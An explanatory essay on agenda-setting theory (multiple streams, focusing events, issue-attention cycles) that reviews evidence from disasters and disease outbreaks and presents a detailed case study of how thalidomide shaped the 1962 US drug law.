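# Focusing events and policy windows: how accidents and AI incidents produce surges of policy and research effort

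## Streams, windows and focusing events: the theory and its terms

Agenda setting is the process by which some public problems get a government's attention and others do not. Officials can deal with only a fraction of the problems that reach them. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from this limit and asks why some problems make it onto an agenda and why some of those do not lead to a policy. Accidents are one way onto the agenda. After a drug injures children, a reactor core melts or a tanker runs aground, a hazard that specialists had discussed for years can become the subject of hearings, bills and budgets. An effort surge is a marked rise in law-making, spending, staff or research after a hazard becomes salient. Such surges have followed some technological accidents but not others. Accidents involving artificial intelligence are now occurring, and what to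 expect after them depends partly on how well the general theory holds up.

Most of that theory goes back to the American political scientist John Kingdon and his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon wanted to know how subjects become prominent in the US federal government. He drew on 247 interviews with people in health and transport policy, conducted between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Other scholars named his account the multiple streams framework and applied it well beyond the US federal government. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, cites reviews that found 645 English-language journal articles applying the framework between 2000 and 2022.

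Kingdon thought that policy solutions often come before the problems they are applied to, whereas in the textbook account officials notice a problem, compare remedies and choose the best one. People inside and outside government develop ideas they like, more or less independently of current problems, and then wait for a problem to which they can attach them. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, call these "solutions looking for suitable problems". The reasoning borrows from the garbage-can model of organisations, in which problems, remedies and participants meet partly by chance. It assumes that policymakers have very little time for any one issue and often do not know early on which policy they prefer. It also assumes that issues are ambiguous in ways that more information cannot resolve, which leaves a good deal of room for persuasion. COVID-19, for example,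 was a matter of public health, civil rights, the economy and globalisation, and no amount of data could settle which of these it "really" was.

### The three streams

Kingdon divided what goes on in and around government into a problem stream, a policy stream and a politics stream.

The problem stream holds conditions that people may or may not come to regard as problems. Officials learn about a condition when an indicator such as the unemployment rate or a count of emissions worsens, when feedback shows that an existing programme is not working, or when a focusing event such as a severe accident suddenly draws attention to it. Kingdon believed that indicators often need such an event to get noticed. An accident can be interpreted in different ways, so somebody has to persuade officials that it is part of a wider problem that government should address. Herweg and her co-authors call this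 person a "problem broker".

Proposals come out of the policy stream, where the officials, academics, consultants and interest groups who work on one area put forward, criticise, amend and combine ideas between events. Together they are called a policy community. Kingdon compared this process to a "primeval soup". It is slow because people have to get used to an unfamiliar idea before they will take it seriously, which Kingdon called softening up. A proposal that comes through this tends to meet certain criteria for survival: specialists believe it would work technically, its cost is tolerable, it fits the community's values, and the public and elected politicians seem likely to accept it. A prepared proposal is one that already exists in usable form before an accident, as a bill, a draft treaty, a standard or a programme.

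The political stream covers who holds office, which parties have a majority, what interest groups want, and the "national mood". Kingdon used that term for officials' perception of public opinion, which can differ from poll results.

Each stream, in Kingdon's words, "has a life of its own". Critics have doubted that the streams are separate, and Herweg and colleagues accept that in practice they may not be. For analysis, they consider it enough that the streams flow as if they were independent. This assumption is useful for studying accidents because an explosion can change the problem stream in an afternoon, but someone still has to draft a bill and win a majority for it.

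### Coupling, and why windows close

A policy window is a short period in which advocates have an unusual chance to get a proposal adopted. Coupling means joining the proposal to a problem and to favourable politics while the window is open. A policy entrepreneur is the person who does the coupling and spends time, reputation or money on it.

Suppose a group of fire engineers has argued for years that tall buildings should have sprinklers. They have costed the scheme and answered the objections, but nothing has happened. Then a fire in a tower kills forty people, and the engineers tell ministers that sprinklers would have saved most of them. Birkland, a political scientist who has studied disasters since the 1990s, describes this as the standard move after an event in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Advocates present the event as a policy failure and offer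 their own remedy. If a minister takes up the scheme, the engineers have coupled the streams.

The fire opened a problem window. Other accidents, a sharply worse indicator or bad feedback can also open one. Herweg and colleagues add that a government is very likely to act once it sees the problem as a threat to its re-election. A political window opens through a change of government or a swing in the national mood, and it calls for a different argument. If there had been no fire but a party that promised safer housing had won an election, the same engineers could have offered the same sprinklers as a way to keep that promise. No window opens in the policy stream, so a better sprinkler does not by itself create a chance to require one.

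A summary of Kingdon's book on the Commons Library site gives several reasons why windows close. People come to believe that the problem has been fixed, whether or not it has. Advocates conclude that their effort is making no progress. The crisis passes, or a key official leaves. Specialists may also fail to agree on one alternative, which leaves ministers who are ready to act without a definite proposal. Opponents of a proposed remedy can help close the window by delaying. Birkland points out that this is a sensible strategy, since it moves the debate from a period of alarm to one when people count the costs. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) estimate that most windows close before anyone has had the chance to use them.

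Kingdon explained how a proposal gets onto the agenda, but not how it gets enacted. In 2015 Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer proposed a second coupling to cover the decision itself. On their account, success at the agenda stage opens a "decision window", and a political entrepreneur takes over. This is a minister or legislator who has to assemble a majority for the proposal but may have had no part in developing it. They offer concessions and package deals, and may also manipulate how colleagues see the proposal. The bargaining takes time and changes the text, so a proposal that reaches the agenda may still be voted down, or pass in a form that its first advocates barely recognise.

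Later scholars have condensed this into one hypothesis, quoted by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Because the hypothesis is only about likelihood, a single accident can't confirm or refute it, whether or not a law follows. Critics have long complained that users of the framework tell stories after the fact instead of testing hypotheses.

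### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. A definition wide enough to include a scanner, which is not an event in any ordinary sense, makes focusing events hard to count or compare.

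Thomas Birkland (1997) narrowed the definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so that a researcher could apply it to a list of incidents. His definition sets five conditions for a potential focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, reproduces it.

A focusing event is sudden. Nobody with a stake in the policy can schedule it, as they could a protest rally, and nobody has time to prepare a response to that particular event. If officials can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it, they can also blame the harm on chance.

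A focusing event is relatively rare. Officials learn about a harm that recurs every week through statistics, which Kingdon calls indicators. The distinction between focusing events and indicators is not sharp. DeLeo and colleagues observe that indicators that accumulate fast enough, as case counts did in the 2009 swine influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can force a subject onto the agenda much as a disaster does.

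A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. Near misses can therefore qualify, as can an incident that injures few people, if it shows convincingly that a worse one could happen.

The actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or "community of interest". An oil spill can harm a particular stretch of coastline, and a dangerous product can harm its users, who may live anywhere but can recognise one another as victims. When a small loss is spread over a whole population, the news media have nobody in particular to show.

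Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Regulators who know of a hazard months before anybody else can settle its interpretation among themselves and keep the number of participants small, but they have no such head start when everybody learns of it at once.

A hazard can evidently dominate politics without a focusing event, as COVID-19 did. DeLeo and colleagues tested the pandemic against the classic definition, using mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. They found that it had a profound effect on both the congressional and media agendas. But they concluded that it did not fit the definition, because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to any place.

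The word "potential" in Birkland's definition matters because nobody can tell on the day of an accident how much attention it will draw or for how long. Birkland calls his theory "retrodictive" for this reason, since researchers learn how focal an event was by watching what came after it. The word also keeps the theory from being circular. If scholars used "focusing event" only for accidents that had moved the agenda, the statement that focusing events move agendas would be true by definition. Birkland's wording lets a researcher pick out events by features visible at the time and then count those that had no effect, of which there are many. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open after experience with a problem has accumulated. A window is more likely to open if the event is severe or if its framing narrows the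 range of plausible remedies. It also matters whether one agency is clearly responsible for the problem or several share it.

### How long a surge lasts

Two accounts besides Kingdon's describe bursts of attention, and they lead to different expectations about what remains afterward.

In 1972, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public suddenly discovers a problem, becomes alarmed, and then loses interest as people realize what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. That realization is enough to reduce concern, even without a solution or an opposing campaign. On this account, a surge of concern should be brief and leave fairly little behind, with the problem still mostly unsolved.

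Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in the 1990s to explain why policy in most areas barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. In the quiet periods, a small group of insiders runs the area, protected by a shared view of it as technical or harmless, and outsiders take no interest. When attention rises, the new attention is usually critical. New participants arrive with a different view, and the insiders lose their monopoly. The burst of attention may be as short as the one Downs described, but policy then settles at a new level, which the new participants and their institutions defend. Spending or staff should therefore rise in a step and stay up, whereas Downs's account implies a spike.

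Birkland's view falls between the two. He accepts the alarmed discovery and the short period of attention, but DeLeo and colleagues stress that, unlike Downs, he allows for lasting change in institutions and attitudes. Their examples are the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and the rebuilding of aviation security after September 11. They also warn that a new law is weak evidence of learning, since many post-disaster measures only send more money to existing programmes. Funding that lasts ten years may therefore be a durable change in effort without any change in method.

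### Four predictions

The theory yields four predictions that the history of actual accidents could contradict.

The theory predicts that hearings and news stories will jump after most serious accidents, but that new laws will follow only some of them. An accident directly affects only the problem stream, while a statute needs all three streams and then a majority. School shootings in the United States, a familiar example, reliably get onto the agenda but seldom change policy, partly because rival advocates define the problem in competing ways. The prediction would be wrong if accidents of a given kind regularly produced statutes, or if major safety laws tended to pass without any earlier rise in attention.

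Organised communities should gain more from events than unorganised ones, because someone has to be in place to do the work of coupling. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) treats the type of event and the organisation of the policy community as important factors in whether an event affects the agenda. Organisation may help less when both sides have it. In Birkland's 1997 book, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which occurred in an already highly polarised arena, had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Organisation should therefore help when some members of the community are ready to press for change and no equally strong camp is ready to stop them. A hazard that had no established advocates but drew as strong a response as hazards that had them would count against the prediction.

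Policies that governments adopt after an event should resemble what specialists had proposed before it, because attention shifts faster than policies can be drafted. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that once attention lurches to a problem it is too late to produce a new solution, so successful entrepreneurs already have one. A researcher can check this prediction by comparing the enacted text with earlier bills and reports. Concessions made in the decision window may alter the details, but the main mechanism (a licence, a liability rule, a required test) should be traceable to an earlier proposal. A law whose central provisions nobody had proposed before the accident would be a clear counterexample.

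The prediction that windows close within months is more specific than anything in the theory, so it can be checked against dates. Kingdon's followers say that windows are short without saying how short. Birkland looked for the effects of an event over the two years after it, while allowing that some fade very quickly and others last much longer. Each case needs two dates, when a bill reached the agenda and when it passed, because a bill may reach the agenda a few weeks after an accident and pass a year and a half later. That delay is consistent with a short window followed by slow bargaining. The prediction would be wrong if a new proposal first got a hearing two years after the event and because of it.

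All four concern agendas and laws, which the framework was built to explain. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg recount how its users have since extended it to decisions, implementation and even the ending of policies, but these are all stages in the life of a public policy. Applying it to research money and staff extends it further. The step is small for a government research programme, which needs an appropriation and therefore a legislative majority. It is larger for a company that moves engineers onto safety work or a foundation that opens a call for grants. Their managers also have little time and a stock of existing plans, so it is reasonable to guess that they too will fund what somebody has already designed. But they answer to no electorate and need no legislative coalition, so they can act within days of an accident and stop without a vote.

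## What witness counts show after four kinds of disaster

The prediction about organised communities rests largely on one study, Birkland's 1998 analysis of published witness testimony from US congressional hearings. It covers testimony on earthquakes and hurricanes from 1960 to 1990, oil spills from 1968 to 1990 and nuclear accidents from 1977 to 1990. For each witness, Birkland coded the topic, the group the witness spoke for and the tone of the testimony. Tone was scored from −1 to +1, with negative scores for witnesses who attacked the status quo and positive scores for those who defended it.

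He then compared testimony about a particular event with testimony about the same hazard that did not discuss a particular event. If accidents only led to more hearings, the two sets of testimony would look much the same.

### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

Testimony about a particular event made up 39 percent of the total for oil spills, against 17 percent for nuclear power. The mean tone of this oil spill testimony was −0.46, while the mean for the remaining oil testimony was −0.06, so critics and defenders nearly balanced when they weren't discussing a particular spill. The two means for nuclear power were nearly the same, at 0.04 and 0.00.

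A mean score of zero could come from a group of neutral engineers, or from equal numbers of anti-nuclear campaigners and utility executives whose scores cancelled out. The second is more likely here, because both camps had organised before the accident at Three Mile Island, and an accident gave each of them a reason to testify.

The fall in tone on oil also has two possible sources. Critics may have made up more of the witness list, or the same sorts of witness may have become harsher. Birkland's counts let a reader separate the two, because he sorted groups into those that favoured a change of policy and those that did not. Pro-change groups supplied 396 of the 480 witnesses in event-centred testimony, or 82.5 percent, and 470 of the 739 in the rest, or 63.6 percent. Mean tone is a weighted average of the two camps:

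mean tone = s × C + (1 − s) × D

Here s is the pro-change share of witnesses, C is the average tone of the pro-change camp and D is the average tone of everybody else. If C and D stay fixed, raising s from 0.636 to 0.825 moves the mean by 0.189 times the distance between the camps. That distance was roughly 1.3 points, so the change in s lowered the mean by about 0.24. The mean fell by 0.40 in total, so about three fifths of the fall came from the change in who testified and the rest from harsher views within the camps. Views must have hardened at least somewhat, because the change in the witness list would have lowered the mean by only 0.38 even if the camps had been as far apart as the scale allows, at −1 and +1.

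Attendance therefore accounted for most of the change. This fits both the prediction about organised communities and punctuated equilibrium theory. But committees choose their witnesses, so a longer list of critics may partly reflect what the chair wanted the public to hear.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Unlike oil and nuclear power, earthquakes and hurricanes have no industries that defend them, and they did similar damage in the period Birkland studied. Comparing earthquakes with hurricanes therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of organisation.

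Only the earthquake field had an organised community, made up of seismologists and structural engineers who had spent years studying how to keep buildings standing. From 1977 they also had a federal research programme, the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which gave them money and a regular reason to appear before Congress. When an earthquake struck, they could explain what it meant and what to do before the next one. Hurricanes had forecasters, but no comparable group that pressed for stronger buildings or for limits on where people could build. Testimony after hurricanes stayed on relief and recovery, and it turned to prevention only after earthquakes.

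Specialists call this kind of prevention "mitigation", a term Birkland uses in *Lessons of Disaster* for any action that lessens the effects of a natural disaster. He observes that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, while the public is much less aware of it. Public demand is therefore unlikely to explain the talk of prevention in Washington, which came from the professionals.

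The contrast is good evidence for the second prediction, but comparing two hazards can't rule out other explanations. Hurricanes come with days of warning, so evacuation can save many people whom an earthquake would catch indoors. That may make sturdier buildings seem less urgent against hurricanes. Hurricanes also come every year in a known season, which makes them weaker focusing events by Birkland's definition.

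The hurricane pattern continued after the period his data cover. A London School of Economics (LSE) summary of a study of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the north-eastern United States in 2012, concludes that where policy change depends on the experience of events, emergency response and short-term concerns tend to come first. It calls this a fundamental weakness in efforts to reduce disaster risk.

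### Limits of the testimony

The split between attendance and harsher views is less certain than the calculation makes it look. Birkland labelled groups as pro-change or not by the tone of the same testimony he then analysed, so the labelling itself creates part of the difference between the camps. Suppose a coastal business association had no complaint about tanker rules until a spill ruined its members' season, and most of its testimony dates from after the spill. Its average tone would put it in the pro-change camp, and the calculation would count its appearance as a change in who testified, even though the association had changed its opinion. The true share of conversion could therefore be larger than two fifths.

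Selection is also a problem. Critics of the oil industry have more reason than its defenders to bring up a spill, so testimony about spills would probably be more hostile even if spills had changed neither the witness list nor anyone's views. Comparing hearings before and after each spill would be a stronger test than comparing testimony about spills with other testimony.

The series end in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and that one spill may account for much of the event-centred testimony on oil. The data also end too soon to show how long the harsher tone lasted.

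Birkland's witness counts are evidence of which problems Congress discussed and with whom. They can therefore support the prediction that organised groups gain more of a hearing from events, but they do not show that those groups got the laws they wanted.

### Which events get attention

The *Congressional Record* and *New York Times* counts that DeLeo and colleagues used to test COVID-19 also cover earlier disease outbreaks. They compared the number of mentions with the number of human cases worldwide in each of 103 quarters. Because mentions are counts, they used a negative binomial regression, in which a coefficient b normally multiplies the expected count by e to the power b. But they read the coefficients directly as percentages. This makes little difference for small ones, but the coefficient for COVID-19 in the *Times* model is 3.394. They report it as an increase of more than 300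 percent, whereas on the usual reading it means about thirty times as many stories.

The table converts the coefficients in this way, so each row gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of cases. A dash means the effect was not distinguishable from zero in the model.

| Outbreak | One standard deviation, in cases | Entries in the *Congressional Record* | Stories in the *New York Times* |
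|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1,729,032 | +103% | about 30 times as many |
| SARS | 685 | +17% | +37% |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | 1,526 | – | +48% |
| Avian influenza | 8 | +37% | – |

Attention did not follow the number of people infected. An increase of eight avian influenza cases was associated with a larger rise in congressional mentions than an increase of 685 SARS cases, presumably because officials feared what the avian virus might become. Swine influenza, which infected hundreds of thousands, had no distinguishable effect in either model. The COVID-19 estimates warrant some caution because they use nine months of data at the end of a 25-year series.

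Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, the first two days after it was introduced. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. None was meant to prevent another pandemic. The pattern is the same as for hurricanes, except that this field had an organised community of specialists, so organisation alone does not guarantee that a legislature will turn to prevention. The timing may have mattered more, as legislators were still in the middle of the emergency. They had time to prepare for avian influenza, which never infected more than 120 people a year, and they revised the organisation of public health emergencies and the liability rules for vaccines.

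Studies that start from well-known disasters can't show how many others went unnoticed. In *Upsetting the agenda*, Alexandrova (2015) instead assembled 4,725 potential focusing events outside the European Union between 1975 and 2012 and looked for each in the published conclusions of the European Council, the regular summit of EU heads of state and government. The list included disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least 100, and every armed conflict in a standard database. Only 97 events, about 2 percent, reached the Council's agenda.

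Events were more likely to reach the Council's agenda if they were man-made, killed more people or happened close to the EU. Neighbouring countries accounted for 8 percent of the potential events but 44 percent of those that the Council took up. Competition from other issues made an event less likely to reach the agenda. The Council issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but did not mention the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which killed over 200,000 people. Its next meeting after the Haitian earthquake dealt only with the Greek debt crisis. Once an event was on the agenda, the attention it got depended on whether the country was a neighbour and how much it traded with the EU, and the death toll no longer explained the differences.

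Alexandrova's finding on man-made events is mostly about violence, and it doesn't show how often technological accidents with few deaths reach the agenda. About 7 percent of violent acts reached it, against 0.5 percent of disasters, but most of the violent acts were wars, which she entered once for each year of fighting. Leaders could mention a war that lasted all year at several summits, while an earthquake was news at only one. Industrial accidents had to meet the same casualty thresholds as floods to be counted. The disaster data also omitted the Amoco Cadiz and Prestige oil spills, both of which the Council discussed.

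Focusing events can be an important cause of change in the agenda even though few of them reach it. Alexandrova cites a 2012 study by van Assche of the Belgian government's agenda, which found that focusing events were behind about 40 percent of the large jumps in attention, while elections and changes of leader seemed not to matter.

### Whether policy follows

In 2017 work on floods, O'Donovan found that policy windows open after experience has accumulated. According to DeLeo and colleagues' summary, the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions may have counted in addition to a government's own. If that holds generally, the countries that have had an unusually bad few years should improve their policies most.

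Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested something close to this in 85 countries. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities to reduce disaster risk, such as early warning. The study compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of natural hazard events in the earlier period, and with the deaths, economic losses and numbers of people affected. It measured the event and impact figures relative to each country's long-term average.

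Countries that had suffered more did not improve their policies more. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and remained so when Nohrstedt and colleagues changed the baseline period and allowed for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Most countries (63 of the 85) reported progress anyway. Countries with similar exposure also reported very different results. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had comparable hazard impacts relative to their own past, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the sample and Japan reported very little.

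The study's main weakness is that governments scored their own work. After a disaster, a government may learn that its warning system is worse than it had believed, and an honest official would then lower the score. The data would show a decline in policy, although the government had only become better informed. The study also adds up hazards over several years, whereas focusing-event theory concerns the shock of particular ones. Even so, the study is strong evidence against any claim that harm alone, however great, brings better policy.

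*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) offers an economic model of why attention might rise after a disaster without policy following. In the model, a disaster makes voters overestimate the danger of another one, so they want more prevention. But it also destroys output, and rebuilding uses up the money and official time that new policy would require. Policy falls short when the demands of rebuilding outweigh the added demand for prevention. A more severe disaster strengthens both effects, and in the worst cases the cost of rebuilding can grow faster than the value voters place on further prevention. The model therefore gives no reason to expect the biggest disasters to produce the most law.

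Galanis and colleagues illustrate their model with an event study of the storms that hit Western Europe in 1990, which they say is not a test of the model. In Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark, the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions than twelve other Western European countries. The gap became statistically significant after three years, at the lenient 10 percent level.

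That caution is right. An event study relies on the two groups having followed similar trends beforehand, and here they did so only because neither had passed any such law in the 1980s. The comparison group also includes Britain, France and Germany, which the same storms hit. The outcome measure misses sea walls and better forecasts, the obvious responses to a storm, so a parliament that paid for them would appear in these data to have done nothing.

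Galanis and colleagues review other findings that suggest this does happen. In 2020, Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray compared 15 cases of extreme weather and found that when local policy changed, it was usually to manage the risk of such weather. They found little evidence of proposals to cut emissions. A 2024 count by Wappenhans and colleagues is closer to Birkland's because it measures what politicians talk about. They searched many statements by European political parties for references to the environment after severe weather. Green parties mentioned the environment more for a short time, but mainstream parties did not.

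## Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until its ban in November 1961. It caused severe deformities in unborn children, some of whom had hands growing directly from the shoulders. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved the drug, and its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* records that the agency identified only 17 American cases.

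Congress rewrote American drug law in October 1962, even though thalidomide had done limited harm in the United States. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments, named after their Senate and House sponsors, required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide did greater harm in other countries, but for the United States it resembled what writers on AI call a warning shot, an incident that shows a larger danger while doing limited harm itself.

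Thalidomide only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. A newspaper story about it came suddenly, but the affected children were born over several years, and American regulators knew of the danger months before the American public did.

### A bill about prices

Drug reform was under way in Washington long before that story, and it was mainly about the cost of drugs. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes how spending on prescription drugs rose in the 1950s and caused economic stress. The Federal Trade Commission reported on the manufacture and pricing of antibiotics in 1958. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, held his first hearing on the industry in December 1959. One of his examples was prednisolone, an arthritis drug that cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and nearly 30 cents to buy. He argued that patients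 could not shop around because the doctor chose the brand but the patient paid for it.

Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, in April 1961. The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly (1962) published its hearings under the bill's first name, the *Drug Industry Antitrust Act*. Three of the bill's measures dealt with patents. Holders of drug patents would have to license them to competitors, certain drugs would have to pass a new test before they could be patented, and companies would have to file their patent agreements with the government. Kefauver had found that rival applicants often agreed on which of them should get a patent, and that the winner then licensed the others and they all charged the same high price.

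The bill also covered safety and quality, and much of that material came from officials. Theodore Ellenbogen drafted drug legislation for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department. In the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he recalled that the department was already considering proof of efficacy when its witnesses mentioned the idea at Kefauver's hearings, and that Kefauver then put it in his bill. He credited Kefauver with other ideas, such as federal licences for drug factories. Ellenbogen was speaking twelve years later about his own department's work, and he said he might be mistaken on some points. Kefauver told the Senate that the FDA had not recommended his bill, although its officials later endorsed most of it. On either account, a proposal to require proof of efficacy existed well over a year before thalidomide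 became news in America.

The Senate Judiciary Committee then narrowed the bill. Its chairman, Senator James Eastland, gave the bill's history in the *Congressional Record* (1962). The antitrust subcommittee approved a revised version in March 1962, five to three along party lines. The full committee removed all three patent measures and chose a register of drug factories over a licensing system. In his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962), dated 10 April, President Kennedy had backed the bill but had already accepted that compulsory licensing needed more study, which he hoped would not delay the rest. The committee sent its version to the Senate on 19 July.

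### Kelsey and the newspaper story

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA acted. The agency could extend that period to 180 days. Global Health Now reports that Kelsey did not trust Merrell's safety data and kept asking for more. The company withdrew its application after the link to birth defects became clear.

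The same law did much less to control drug trials. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, a company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label identified it as experimental. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way.

On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story under a headline that called her a "heroine". Four days later the Judiciary Committee still reported its weakened bill. Pressure built over the next two weeks. *The President's News Conference* (1962) records Kennedy saying on 1 August that the committee's bill "does not go far enough". A column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1962) describes a cartoon from around that time, in which Eastland and a Republican colleague read about deformed infants while Kefauver's bill lies in the waste basket behind them.

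Kennedy sent Eastland amendments, dated 3 August, to strengthen the bill. The committee began meeting on them on 6 August and voted unanimously for a stronger bill on 20 August. The Senate passed it without dissent three days later. The House accepted the final text 347 to 0 on 4 October, as Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 226* shows. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the *Post* story.

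### The bill before and after the news

The committee's bill came out on 19 July, after the story but before any response to it, so it shows what Congress was ready to do without thalidomide. The table compares the bill with what followed.

| Provision | Committee bill of 19 July | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licences on drug patents | Removed | Kefauver proposed a version on the Senate floor and lost |
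| New patent test for certain drugs | Replaced by health officials' advice to the Patent Office | No change |
| Federal licences for drug factories | Replaced by a register | No substantial change |
| Company records and reports on experience with new drugs | Included | No change |
| Proof that a new drug works | Included | Kept, in a revised section |
| Controls on manufacturing quality | Included | Considerably stronger, in Kefauver's judgement |
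| Immediate suspension of a drug that poses an imminent hazard | Absent | Added |
| FDA power to require animal tests before human trials | Absent | Added on the Senate floor |
| Consent of people in drug trials | Absent | Added, with exceptions |

The committee had removed the patent measures before the thalidomide news had any effect, and the news did not lead the Senate to restore them. The birth defects were a reason to demand safer drugs but had no bearing on what an antibiotic should cost. Kefauver's floor amendment would have applied only if a manufacturer charged druggists more than five times the cost of production and research, and it would have given the patent holder three years of exclusive sales and then a royalty of 8 percent. The *New York Times* article *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* reports that he lost the vote on it on the same day that he won the one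 on animal tests.

Part of the price campaign survived because it could also pass as a safety measure. The law required labels to show a drug's generic name in type at least half as large as its brand name. Kefauver expected this to help doctors prescribe cheaper versions of unpatented drugs. He conceded in the *Congressional Record* that the bill did nothing to lower the price of patented drugs.

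The law's best-known requirement, proof of efficacy, would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and against morning sickness. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* disputes the usual account by pointing out that the FDA had kept the drug off the market with its existing powers over safety. Kefauver had an older argument for the requirement. He told the Senate that since 1913 makers of drugs for hogs had had to show that their products worked, while makers of drugs for people had not. The requirement resembles what Kingdon's followers call a solution looking for a suitable problem. Thalidomide fit it only loosely, but was enough to get it passed.

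Even the power to suspend a dangerous drug immediately, which the committee added in August, had been proposed before the thalidomide news broke. Kennedy pointed out on 1 August that it was already in the administration's bill, which Representative Oren Harris had introduced in May.

Thalidomide exposed a gap in the rules for drug trials, the area where Congress had the least prepared. Eastland's section-by-section summary of the committee's bill includes no consent requirement, even after the August revision. The enacted law told investigators to inform patients that a drug was experimental and to obtain their consent, unless they thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests, which left the decision largely to the doctor. The clause on animal tests was also a quick response. Kefauver assured the Senate that tests on rabbits would have revealed the deformities. But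 *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* observes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. A company could therefore have tested the drug on animals and found nothing.

It is harder to settle whether any law would have passed without thalidomide. The historian who interviewed Ellenbogen for the National Library of Medicine thought it probably would not have. *Time*'s *Medicine*, written when Kennedy signed the bill, credited the national shock more than Kefauver's three years of investigation. But the committee had sent its July bill to the Senate before the news had any effect, and Kennedy had backed an earlier version in April, although he found the July one too weak. By Kefauver's estimate, the drug manufacturers had accepted about three quarters of his provisions at hearings that ended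 in February 1962, although the American Medical Association had supported none of them. A mild law therefore seems possible even without thalidomide. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* allows for this, describing a Congress ready either to block reform or to accept only modest rules. Clarke goes too far in suggesting that without Kelsey perhaps nobody would have proposed the legislation, since Kefauver introduced his bill fifteen months before the *Post* wrote about her.

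### Tragedy and politics in 1938

The law that Kelsey used also followed a drug disaster. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Companies did not then need approval to sell a new drug. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, and an FDA page, *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*, calls the deaths the tipping point.

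Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1962 Act to examine what they call a commonplace among scholars, that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They point out that these events differ widely and include works of journalism, instantaneous disasters and slow epidemics. Thalidomide fits two of these types, since it caused a slow epidemic in Europe but became a focusing event in the United States through a piece of journalism.

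Judging by the chronology, the 1938 Act owed much to politics. *Part II* of the FDA's own history of drug law traces the push for a new statute to the early Roosevelt years, when the agency sought wider powers and journalists and consumer groups took up the cause. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* recounts a five-year struggle between interest groups, most of it before the Elixir poisonings. But the deaths seem to have changed the bill's contents as well as its chances of passing. Ellenbogen, who had studied the Act's legislative history but had not worked on the Act, said that the section on new drugs "came in almost accidentally" after the deaths.

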